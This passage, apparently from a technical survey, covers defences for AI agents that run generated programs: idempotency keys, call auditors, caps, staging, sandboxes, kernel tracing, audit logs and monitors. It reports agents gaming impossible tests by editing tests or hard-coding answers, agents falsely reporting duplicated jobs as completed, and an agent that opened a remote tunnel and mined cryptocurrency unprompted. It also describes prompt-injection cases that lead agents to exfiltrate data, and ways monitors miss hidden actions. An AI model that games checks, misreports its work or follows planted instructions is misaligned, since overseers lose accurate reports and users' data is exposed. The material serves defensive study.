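Retries and replays are safe only if the tools are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. Closing an account that is already closed usually changes nothing. But if `close_account` also refunded the customer's balance each time, a retry could pay the customer twice.

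OpenAI advises developers to make functions idempotent where possible. A common method is to attach a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to each request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result without repeating the action. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) store keys for 24 hours by default, so they would treat a retry after a two-day wait for approval as a new request.

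*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on jobs such as billing customers and posting announcements, using simulated services that sometimes failed. When a service had done the work but its confirmation got lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked before trying again, but they repeated it in 56% of cases when the original request was still on its way.

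Checking can't solve this problem by itself, because the agent can't tell a lost request from a delayed one. In both cases it gets a timeout and then finds that nothing has changed. The agent has to resend a lost request to finish the job, but resending a delayed one makes the action happen twice. Li proves that no strategy based on checking can avoid this without a known limit on the delay. Keys helped much more than checking, reducing duplicates from 28% to 4% when every non-idempotent action accepted one. Agents that had duplicated an action still reported the job as completed in 90% of cases.

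These agents made direct calls, so the model could decide what to do after each failure, whereas a program does only what its code provides for. The closest thing to a program in the study is a wrapper that automatically retried failed calls up to three times. With the wrapper, the share of jobs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Keys also fail if the model generates a new one for the same action. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money, then restored it to a saved state from before the transfer. The agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the simulated bank accepted it as a new payment in all ten trials. Cloudflare's replay avoids this by reusing recorded results, but an agent that writes a new program after a failure could make the same mistake. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each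 intended action and reuse it for every retry.

### Rules about sequences of calls

The harness can also allow or block a call based on what the program has already done. In the policy language of *Sapien* (2026), a developer describes the permitted sequences of calls, and the harness allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could still become a permitted sequence. Rules can compare values from different calls, so the company could stop the 30 bad closures by requiring each closure to follow a lookup of the same account that returned a login date more than a year old.

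Someone has to write that rule in advance. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a language model write rules for each task. Before the agent reads any outside data, this model receives the user's request and the list of available tools. It produces an *intent graph*, which sets out the steps the task needs, the tools and arguments allowed in each step, and which steps must come first. Ordinary code then checks each call:

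1. If the tool isn't in the graph, or a required earlier step hasn't happened, the auditor blocks the call.
2. If the arguments break the limits for that step, it flags the call.
3. It works out which later steps the call would unlock, and blocks the call if they appear to give the agent administrative powers.
4. If the call's text arguments overlap with those of a call that failed a check in the past 30 seconds, it flags the call.

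The checks typically take 5.7 microseconds per call. As with CaMeL's plans, an attacker can't change the graph by planting instructions in outside data. In one test, a user asks who else is invited to an event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups, so the auditor blocks the email.

Shavit tested the auditor on recorded AgentDojo sessions from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 45.7% of attacked sessions without the auditor and an estimated 3.3% with it, if an attack counts as stopped only when the auditor caught its first step. But the auditor flagged or blocked something in 40% of harmless tasks. The graph often left out a tool the task needed, or required an order the agent didn't follow.

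Many false alarms came from lookups of the user's own data, which do little harm unless the agent then changes or sends something. Exempting these lookups reduced false alarms without letting more attacks reach a harmful step:

| Version | Attacks that completed a harmful step | Harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 45.7% | – | – |
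| List of allowed tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Full auditor | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Full auditor, lookups exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Allowed tools and argument limits, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

Shavit also had a reasoning model, which could not see tool results, review the calls that remained flagged or blocked. It cleared 22–25% of the harmless calls and none of the harmful ones, and took about 3.6 seconds per call.

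A simpler defence did nearly as well in AgentDojo's own live tests of the same agent. A model chose the relevant tools before the agent started, which reduced the attack success rate to 6.5%, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. Shavit's figures are less certain because they come from replaying old sessions, which assumes that a blocked agent doesn't find another way to carry out the attack. A live trial couldn't resolve this uncertainty because the newer GPT-5.2 resisted all 20 attacks without any auditor.

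The auditor probably wouldn't help with the account program. Its graph would allow `get_account` followed by `close_account`, perhaps only for the 200 listed accounts, and all 42 closures fit that plan. Requiring a lookup before a closure wouldn't help either, because one lookup would allow the program to close every account. The test sessions were also only three to five calls long, so the false-alarm rates may not apply to a program that makes 242 calls.

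### Caps and dry runs

A cap limits the damage without requiring a judgment about each call. Dunkel's system limits how many calls a program can make and how long it can run. For stored programs, the time limit is 30 seconds by default and 120 seconds at most. If each call took 0.2 seconds, a 30-second limit would stop the account program after about 150 of its 242 calls.

A cap on a particular action is more useful. If the company capped closures at 15, the program would stop there. At least three of those closures would be wrong, because only 12 accounts are inactive. If the accounts came up in random order, about 11 would be wrong (15 × 30/42 ≈ 10.7). The cap would still spare about 19 customers, and the stop would alert an operator who had expected only a dozen closures. The harness would need to count closures across the whole job, or the agent could start another program and close 15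 more.

In a *dry run*, the harness carries out the lookups but records the closures without making them. The employee gets a list of 42 accounts before any are closed. The list should include last-login dates, since names alone wouldn't show that 30 of those dates are blank.

Dry runs work well for the account program because no later step depends on whether an account closure succeeds. A program that creates a record and then edits it is harder to dry-run, because the harness has to simulate the new record.

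The data can also change before the real run. If the company runs the program again after approval, it might close accounts that weren't on the approved list. If it uses the saved list, it might close the account of a customer who has just returned. It would be safer to use the saved list but recheck each login date just before closing the account.

### Committing changes together

*Staging* holds back a program's changes until the harness has checked them together. The harness then *commits* them, which makes them take effect, or discards them. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, treat changes differently depending on whether they can be delayed or undone:

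- Changes that the harness can hold back, such as edits to local files, wait until the commit.
- Reversible changes in outside services, such as hotel bookings, take effect immediately. If the job fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails, wait until the commit. The agent receives a reply saying that the action is in a queue.

In one test, Atomix held back all 500 emails it should have stopped and sent all 500 valid ones. In another, where each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of 30 retail tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Most alternatives completed 0–7%, but restarting from saved checkpoints did about as well as Atomix, at 53%. Atomix doesn't check whether the changes are right, so the developer has to add that check.

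*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also checks the staged changes as a group. In one case, a cleanup command deletes many files inside a folder that the agent is allowed to edit. Cordon records the deletions in a temporary copy, finds that there are too many, and discards all the deletions. If Cordon staged the account closures with a limit of 15, all 42 accounts would stay open, whereas a cap during the run would let 15 close.

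Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its main test, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. But Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the test is weak evidence of how often Cordon would help in ordinary use.

Even after approval, the 42 closures might not all succeed. If the account service accepts one closure at a time, the connection could fail after the 20th. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software outside the services can't guarantee that separate actions will all succeed or all fail. The account service could provide that guarantee by closing a whole list in a single database transaction.

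### Stopping halfway and undoing the changes

Caps, timeouts, rejections and crashes can all leave a job half finished. If a cap stopped the account program after 15 closures, the program would not reach its last line, so the model would receive an error but no count. The harness could use its own records to give the model a list of the completed closures. Without that list, the model might start again or incorrectly report that nothing had changed.

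A half-finished job can be worse than one that never started. If a program moves customers to a new service by closing each old account and then opening a new one, stopping between the two steps leaves a customer with no account. After a crash, it may also be unclear how much the program did. If a command was running when Cordon crashed, Cordon may require a person to review what happened.

*Rollback* means trying to undo the changes a program has already made. Cloudflare lets developers write a `revert` function for each kind of action. The one for `close_account`, for example, could reopen the account. During a rollback, Cloudflare's software runs these functions for the completed calls, in reverse order. It skips any action without a `revert` function and continues if a reversal fails. It marks the run `rolled_back` if at least one reversal succeeds, so some accounts could still be closed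 after a run with that status.

Rolling back the whole account program would also reopen the 12 accounts it correctly closed. It wouldn't recall any emails telling customers that their accounts had closed, or make up for the time they couldn't log in. Support for rollback seems rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works.

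### Sandboxes for unmediated programs

When the agent runs `close_inactive.py` in a shell, the harness has no nested calls to pause. The company can still run the script in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. Cordon's sandbox lets a command read the system files it needs but change files only in a temporary copy of the working folder. It blocks network access by default but can allow connections to listed hosts through a *proxy*, software that relays the traffic.

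After the command finishes, Cordon finds and stages the file changes, so they can be reviewed and discarded even if they came from an unmediated program. In one test, a routine-looking helper command tried to add data to the settings for SSH, a remote login system. Cordon caught the change in the temporary copy and discarded it.

Network requests are harder to take back. If the proxy has already forwarded a request to close an account, the service may have closed it. A list of allowed hosts can't block the closures without also blocking the lookups, which go to the same host.

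A sandbox limits where a program can have effects, but doesn't check whether those effects serve the user's purpose. The mass deletion that Cordon stopped was confined to a permitted folder, so an ordinary sandbox would have allowed it. For the account job, the company could give the script a credential that permits only lookups, and have the agent close the approved accounts through the harness.

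## Tracing a program from the operating system

A sandbox limits what `close_inactive.py` can reach, but the company may also want to know what the script did within those limits. The harness recorded only the command that started the script. *Runtime tracing* records what a program does while it runs, usually from the operating system. It works on unmediated programs because they still depend on the operating system for every file and network connection.

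### System calls and eBPF

The core of an operating system, the *kernel*, controls the disk, the network and the rest of the hardware. To use any of these, a program has to make a *system call*, a request that the kernel carries out for it. On Linux, `openat` opens a file, `execve` runs a program and `connect` opens a network connection. Python, Bash and compiled programs all make the same calls, so a tracer doesn't have to analyze the language a script is written in.

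System calls also contain the final values of their arguments. A script can hide a file name from static analysis by assembling it from pieces, but it has to pass the finished name to the kernel to open the file. Downloaded code and subprocesses make system calls too, so their activity appears in a trace even though the script doesn't contain their code.

An old Linux tool, `strace`, lists the system calls a program makes, but it can slow the program down considerably. Newer tools use *eBPF*, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe how it works:

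1. A developer writes a small program and chooses an event for it to monitor, such as the start of a new process.
2. Before loading the program, a *verifier* in the kernel analyzes it. The verifier rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use memory safely.
3. Each time the event occurs, the kernel runs the program, which can update a shared table and send a record to ordinary monitoring software.

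The operating system can trace a script without changes to the script's code, and the script can't turn the tracing off unless it gains administrator rights or breaks into the kernel.

### Effects without purposes

As *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out, the kernel receives calls such as `connect` and `write`, not "send email" or "query database". The kernel also has no information about what the user asked for. The agent's transcript, by contrast, contains the request and the model's plan but not what the resulting programs did.

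Engineers at Alibaba had to trace suspicious network traffic to an AI agent by hand while training a model called ROME, as *Let It Flow* (2025) recounts. The company's firewall had flagged a burst of traffic from the training servers, and the engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent had run code. In one case the agent had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside address, and it had also used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, though it had not been prompted to do either.

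System activity alone can leave it unclear whether an agent is even involved. In a small test of ways to find unapproved agents on company computers, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that behavioural rules flagged 4 of 9 harmless workloads, including an ordinary software installation and programs that behaved like agents. A detector that relied on identifying the AI service behind an agent flagged none of the nine and, in most runs, found every agent.

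In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules that developers had written for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They judged that about 45% of the rules could be checked from system events, though often only after someone had specified details such as which command runs the tests. A single event was enough to check 29% of the rules, including "Never push to main directly". Another 16% required a record of several events, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a set of changes. The other rules depended on what files contained (38% of the total) or on reasoning or style (17%).

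The company's rule about inactive accounts is outside that 45%, because it depends on login dates held by a remote service.

### How AgentSight links the two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automates the kind of matching that Alibaba's engineers did by hand. It records an agent's exchanges with its model and the system activity that follows, then links them.

Prompts and responses are encrypted on the network, but the agent's encryption library has to handle them as readable text. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes copy each message just before encryption or just after decryption, so AgentSight can record it without changing the agent's code.

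For system activity, AgentSight builds a *process tree*, which records which process started which. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the agent's part of the tree. AgentSight then uses three clues to link the remaining events to a model response:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
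- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in a system call.

All three clues would probably link the start of the account script to the right response. The model writes `python close_inactive.py`, and moments later a descendant process of the agent runs Python with that file name. The later account closures would be linked to the response more weakly. If each of the 242 calls took 0.2 seconds, the script would run for about 48 seconds, so nearly all its traffic would fall outside the time window. AgentSight would have to rely on the fact that the traffic came from a process it had already linked to the response.

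Once AgentSight has linked the events, a second model reviews them and explains whether they look suspicious. This review runs separately from the agent's work, so a warning may arrive after the agent has caused damage.

In the main test, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt. Following that prompt, the agent read a system file listing the machine's users and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The reviewing model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

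This shows that the links can give a reviewer enough context to recognize an attack. But Zheng and colleagues report only one attack and no false-positive rate. The agent's prompts can also carry an attacker's text from web pages to the reviewing model. Anthropic avoids this risk by withholding tool results from its auto mode classifier.

### Effects that come later

AgentSight can fail to link an action to the model's response if the action happens long afterward, in a later session, or in a process that the agent didn't start. Suppose the agent schedules `close_inactive.py` to run overnight. The system's scheduler starts the script hours later, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent and the time window has long passed. The file name still matches, but AgentSight's filter discards the event before names are compared.

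Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching labels to the things the agent uses. Their tool also reads model traffic at the encryption library. When the agent sends its model a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe creates a numbered label for that exchange, which then spreads by fixed rules:

1. A process passes its label to any process it starts.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file.
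3. A process that later opens or runs the file receives the label.
4. Labels also pass through *sockets*, the endpoints that programs use to communicate over a network.

For the overnight job, the agent's process would put its label on `close_inactive.py` when it saved the file. The label would pass to Python when it opened the file that night, and then to Python's connection to the account service. The company could trace the connection back to the exchange in which the model wrote the script, even if the agent had stopped running hours earlier.

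Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, the agent scheduled a script that later gave an attacker remote control of the machine. In the other, the agent changed a file of standing instructions in one session, and an agent in a later session followed the new instructions and ran an unauthorized command. AgentLoupe linked both actions to the exchanges that caused them, using 165 log entries for the scheduled script and 126 for the changed instructions. A model that reviewed the traces gave both attacks its highest reported threat level.

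Bao and colleagues say AgentSight would have missed these links. This claim follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a side-by-side test on such cases for future work.

*Agent-Warden* uses similar labels for processes and files but doesn't read model traffic, so it can trace an action to an agent but not to a particular exchange with the model. In its test, a script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two kinds of processor and two versions of the tool.

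Labels can also spread too far. If the account script adds a line to a shared log file, every program that later opens the log may receive the script's label, including programs that ignore the new line. AgentLoupe reduces this spread by giving each independent prompt a new label and recording a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels create false links or miss real ones.

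Both tools slow the agent only slightly. The table shows how much longer three tasks took than with no tracing. AgentSight appears twice because Bao and colleagues tested it again on their own machine:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, retest | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

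These averages come from only three to five runs per task. Small differences may be noise, because the time an agent takes also depends on the network and on how many exchanges it has with its model. AgentLoupe's extra overhead comes mainly from the labels. With label-spreading turned off, its overhead was between −0.1% and 3.1%.

### Error rates on a broader test

Neither *AgentSight* nor *AgentLoupe* measures detection and false alarms on a broad set of tasks. The best available figures come from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a different kind of tool that applies fixed rules to system-call traces and holds back a command's changes until the rules allow them.

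Tether tracks where sensitive data may have gone. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second because its trace shows that the file has changed. A check based only on the command's text would have to treat both uploads the same way.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two sets of software and system-administration tasks. They compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, with and without Tether's rules in its instructions:

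| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts when the command line didn't reveal what the script would do. This is some of the most direct evidence that tracing can catch harm in generated programs when a review before the run misses it. But Sistla and colleagues don't report how many of the missed attacks were hidden this way.

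The test behind the 100% included only runs that Tether could trace and model, which makes the result less impressive. In one set of tasks, 28.2% of runs required a judgment about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file was malicious. In the other, 22.1% did. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect and refuse these operations, but it can't follow what happens inside them. The researchers also refined their rules using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may raise more false alarms on new work.

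Of the 74 false alarms, 17 resulted from the method itself. When an agent searches a whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, including secret ones. The trace doesn't show whether the agent used anything from those files, so Tether treats them as used. Most of the other false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, which a company might well want to know about.

### What a trace shows about the 42 closures

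A trace of the account script would show Python starting, opening `close_inactive.py` and connecting to the account service's network address. It would then show a long series of encrypted messages, and finally the script printing its one-line report. An analyst might guess from the size and order of the messages that some of them closed accounts, but couldn't tell which accounts.

A system-call trace would not show the mistake, because the script applies `or 0` in its own memory without making a system call. With AgentSight or AgentLoupe, a reviewer could find that line in the recorded model response, but not the 30 blank dates.

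Tether's rules probably wouldn't stop the script either, because a list of permitted destinations can't separate the closures from the lookups.

The company could recover the missing details by decrypting the script's traffic. Python normally uses OpenSSL for encrypted connections, so a probe like AgentSight's could copy the 242 requests and their responses. The trace would then include the 42 account numbers and the 30 blank dates, much as the harness's record would for a mediated program. AgentLoupe would need changes to do this, because it keeps only messages it recognizes as prompts, responses or tool calls. A probe on OpenSSL would also miss traffic from programs that use other encryption code, which is usually the case for those written in Go.

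Another option is to send the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. Tether uses a proxy because network system calls reveal only a numerical address, while the proxy can record the web address and contents of each request. The prototype decrypts secure traffic only for the simulated services in its tests. To decrypt traffic to real services, the company would have to set up the script's machine to trust the proxy.

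The account service could also keep its own log, which would list all 42 closures even if the script encrypted its requests. The log would usually identify the credential used for each request, but the company would need the system trace to link the request to the program and the model exchange behind it.

### Privacy, volume and access

Reading an agent's model traffic means copying everything the agent sends to its model, which can include private source code, customers' messages and passwords. If the company also decrypted the account script's traffic, it would copy all 200 customer records into the trace. These tools give their traces to another model for review, so the data may leave the company if an outside provider runs that model.

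The number of events can also be a problem. Complicated commands can make thousands of system calls, and listing one folder can produce hundreds of records. Tether groups routine reads of system folders and ignores the standard files that programs open when they start, unless something has modified them. Even after merging events, AgentSight recorded 3,153 of them from a team of six coding agents. The company would need to search or summarize a trace like that before an employee could review it.

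Some activity is missing from the trace because certain Linux interfaces let programs move data without the usual read and write calls. Cui and colleagues say that Agent-Warden doesn't record these transfers, while Tether blocks access to the interfaces. Agent-Warden keeps its file labels in memory, so restarting the machine erases them. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably erase them too.

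Tracing also requires control of the machine. Loading eBPF programs normally takes administrator rights, and AgentLoupe's scanning method needs Linux 5.17 or later. A company can meet these requirements on its own servers, but usually not when the program runs in a container hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic, because the provider controls the kernel. On its own servers, the company should also make sure the agent doesn't have administrator rights, which it could use to disable the tracing.

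## Audit logs that record both the program and its effects

A trace of the account script, or a list of its nested calls, helps a later investigation only if the company keeps it. Suppose the holder of account A-0093 complains three months after the job that the company closed the account while it was still in use. An employee who had no part in the job must then use the audit log to work out what happened, in what order, on whose authority and why.

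If the log contains only the actions the model took, the whole job is one entry:

```
14:02:10  agent-7  shell  python close_inactive.py  exit 0
          output: Closed 42 inactive accounts.
```

The entry has no account numbers, so the employee can't confirm that the agent closed A-0093. It also doesn't show who requested the job or who approved the command. The rule for closing accounts was in `close_inactive.py`, which the agent may since have changed or deleted. The log would have the same gaps for a mediated program if the company recorded only the model's call to the code tool.

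Logging more tool calls doesn't always help. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that follows instructions hidden in a bug report. It reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The logs show only "seemingly legitimate tool invocations" and omit the text of the bug report, which would explain them.

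### A record of one wrongful closure

An adequate record connects the user's request to the program, the program to each call, and each call to its effect. For account A-0093, it might contain the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Close every account with no login for a year", from employee E-17, with the list of 200 accounts |
| Program | The exact text that ran, and its hash |
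| Version and environment | Versions of the model, harness, Python and tools; start time 14:02:10 |
| Identifiers | Program run `srvtoolu_0001`; lookup `toolu_0156`; closure `toolu_0157` |
| Resolved arguments | `A-0093` for both calls |
| Results | Lookup: `last_login` is `null`. Closure: `ok` |
| Observed effect | The account service's own log shows A-0093 changing from open to closed at 14:02:41 |
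| Approval | E-17 approved the whole program at 14:02:05; nobody approved this closure separately |
| Exit status | Completed, with the output "Closed 42 inactive accounts." |

The harness should save the program's text when the program runs, because the agent could edit the file after a reviewer has read it. The record includes the start time because the program calculates its cutoff from the clock. It lists the effect separately from the tool's result because a tool can report success when nothing has changed.

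The harness can fill in most of the record for a mediated program from the nested calls and their `caller` fields. For a script run in a shell, the company would have to combine a system trace with either decrypted traffic or the account service's log.

With this record, the employee can trace the fault in four steps:

1. Search for A-0093 and find the closure.
2. Follow its identifier to the program, and find the line containing `or 0`.
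3. Open the lookup that came just before the closure, and find the blank login date.
4. Search the same run for other closures that followed a blank date, and find the remaining 29 customers.

The third step works only if the company kept the lookup result. Without it, the 12 proper closures and the 30 bad ones look identical in the log, because each has only an account number and a result of `ok`. The employee could tell from `or 0` that the program would close an account with no login date, but not whether any account lacked one. The account service might still have the blank dates, but someone could have since repaired the records or deleted them along with the closed accounts.

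Some logs keep a *hash* of a result instead of the result. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If the company had a backup of A-0093's record, it could use the hash to confirm that the program had received the same version. The company couldn't tell from the hash alone that the date was blank.

### What the OpenTelemetry format includes

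Companies can use a common format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes operational records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. A *span* is a timed record of one operation and can identify the larger operation it belongs to. The conventions recommend including the tool's name and the call's identifier, but make the arguments and results optional, so software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them.

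With those defaults, a fully instrumented run of the account program would produce 200 spans named `execute_tool get_account` and 42 named `execute_tool close_account`, with no account numbers or login dates. The spans would show the order of the calls but not which customers they affected.

If the company turned on the optional fields, the log would include the program's text, as an argument to the code tool, and the arguments and results of each nested call. It would still lack approvals and effects observed independently of the tool's result, because OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no fields for them.

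OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for the agent's name, identifier and version. The company TinyFish points out in a newsletter that these fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorized it or under what constraints. A company can add its own fields for this, but other companies' tools may not be able to interpret them.

Operators often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. A sample is enough to measure how fast a service responds, but an audit log must record all 42 closures.

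The format is also unfinished. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development on 21 August, with no official release. A company that keeps logs for years should therefore record which version of the conventions it used.

### When the law requires a log

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. The article doesn't list program text or nested calls, so it is unclear whether a log of top-level calls would be enough.

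The logging duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

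SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the first group includes uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control. Closing inactive customer accounts probably isn't a high-risk use for most companies. An agent that rejected job applicants because their records lacked a date might well be high-risk, even if it made the same programming mistake.

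Article 26(6) requires a business that uses a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide to the Act by the company BAUER GROUP. Six months could be too short for the account job. The rule in that job lets customers stay away for up to a year, so some of the 30 might not try to log in until after the logs were gone.

### Making the agent state its reasons

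The record for A-0093 contains the user's reason for the job, but not the agent's reason for writing `or 0`. In the coding agent that Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built, the harness won't run a shell command until the model has declared what kind of action it is and why it is taking it. The harness then processes the command as follows:

1. It checks that the declared type is one of seven, and that the reason has at least 20 characters. If not, it rejects the command and logs the attempt.
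2. It runs the command in a sandbox with no network access.
3. It compares the files in the agent's working folder before and after the command.
4. It checks whether the changes fit the declared type.
5. It adds the declaration, the output, the file changes and any problems to a journal that the agent can't reach.

Three of the types, `collect-info`, `test-hypothesis` and `verify`, describe actions that should change nothing. The other four are `setup`, `change-state`, `revert` and `cleanup`. Suppose an agent is told to make some tests pass. It disables a line of the test file and declares the command as `test-hypothesis`. The harness finds that the file has changed and records a *contradiction*.

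It records a weaker *warning* when a command looks suspicious but its effects don't disprove the declaration. It also flags every change to files the operator has marked as protected, such as tests, regardless of what the agent declared. In an optional stricter mode, it refuses a command declared as read-only if its text contains an operation that changes something.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested the journal on ImpossibleBench, a set of 206 coding tasks whose tests conflict with the written requirements or with each other. An honest agent should report the faulty test. An agent can pass only by changing the tests or by tailoring its code to the wrong answer, and fixed rules identify both. Two people then read the stated reasons for the actions involved and judged whether they disclosed the cheating:

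| Model | Completed runs | Runs with cheating | Disclosed in a stated reason | Contradicted by file changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 |

The journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs, or 90%. One agent wrote that it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The three runs whose declarations contradicted their effects were among the 44, so comparing the two exposed no cheating beyond what the agents' stated reasons had already revealed.

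The comparison had few chances to work because the agents usually changed code with file-editing tools. They used those tools 1,989 times, but declared only 98 shell commands as `change-state`. The harness assigns the type of each file edit, so the agent makes no claim that could be false. In 33 of the 49 runs, the agent tailored its code to a faulty test, and it made all of those changes with a file tool.

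Bobadilla and colleagues note that the harness could also require agents to declare a type for file edits. This would catch an agent that declared an edit read-only, but not one that hard-coded an answer and truthfully declared the edit `change-state`.

The result therefore depends heavily on how candid the agents were. If they had declared the same types but given harmless-sounding reasons, the journal would have exposed at most three of the 49 runs, about 6%. If they had also chosen accurate types, it would have exposed none. The five runs that went undetected involved little concealment. In three, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as that the test was incorrect. In the other two, it gave a general reason for changing the code.

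These agents also had no obvious motive to hide anything. Their instructions covered only how to use the harness, and nothing in the experiment penalized them for admitting what they did. The 90% figure is better evidence of how openly two open-weight models cheat on impossible tests than of how well a journal would expose an agent trying to deceive its overseers.

Some parts of the journal don't depend on the agent's honesty. If the operator had marked the test files as protected, the harness would have flagged all 16 runs in which the agent tampered with them, along with any honest repairs. The journal also keeps the exact changes to each file, so a reviewer who read them could find a table of hard-coded answers even if the agent gave a reason such as "simplify the calculation". In the experiment, the two raters assessed only runs that fixed rules had already identified as cheating, so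 it didn't measure how often a reviewer would find the right entry unaided or wrongly accuse an honest agent.

The agent's stated reason for the account program would probably be sincere but wrong. The agent might declare `change-state` and write "Close accounts with no login for a year", which is true of 12 of the closures but doesn't justify 30 others. If the sandbox let the script contact the account service, the harness would find no changed files and record a warning that a `change-state` command had changed nothing. The harness would need the account service's log to compare the declaration with what really happened.

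### Finding the important decision in a long record

A full record of 242 calls is tedious to read, so a company may ask a model to find the parts that matter. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find decisions that an agent made by itself and that the user would probably want to check. In one example, an agent drops incomplete records from an analysis, which can change whom the results describe. The account program's treatment of missing dates is a similar decision.

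Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three tasks with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP:** The monitor receives a project's code and a requirements document from which the researchers have removed about five requirements. It must find choices in the code that the document no longer settles.
- **SilentSwap:** The document is complete, but the researchers have changed five behaviours in the code without causing any existing test to fail. The monitor must find and explain the changes.
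- **FeedbackTrace:** The monitor receives the record of a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to something. It must identify the decision that led to the objection.

FeedbackTrace is the closest to reading an audit log, because the other two tasks provide finished code instead of a record of actions. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first on the original material and then with an *evidence graph*. To build the graph from a session, ordinary software groups each user request with the actions and responses that followed, then groups related activities together. Every item keeps a link to its source. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the eight models for identifying the right decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

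| Task | Original material | With the evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Each score is the average of two other models' verdicts on the answers. The best monitor scored only about half the available points on FeedbackTrace. On a separate measure, the eight monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the original record, and in 37% to 61% with the graph.

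For the three models in this comparison, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of records, typically about 9,500 tokens long, to 42% in the longest third, typically about 86,000. The graph raised that share by about 11 percentage points for the longest records. This matters for an audit log that keeps every nested call, because the detail that makes a fault possible to find also gives the monitor more to search through.

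These scores probably understate what a company could achieve today. Sun and colleagues ran every monitor with its step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to low, and stronger models have come out since. But because every FeedbackTrace session contains a decision that a user objected to, the scores don't measure how many needless questions a monitor would raise about ordinary sessions.

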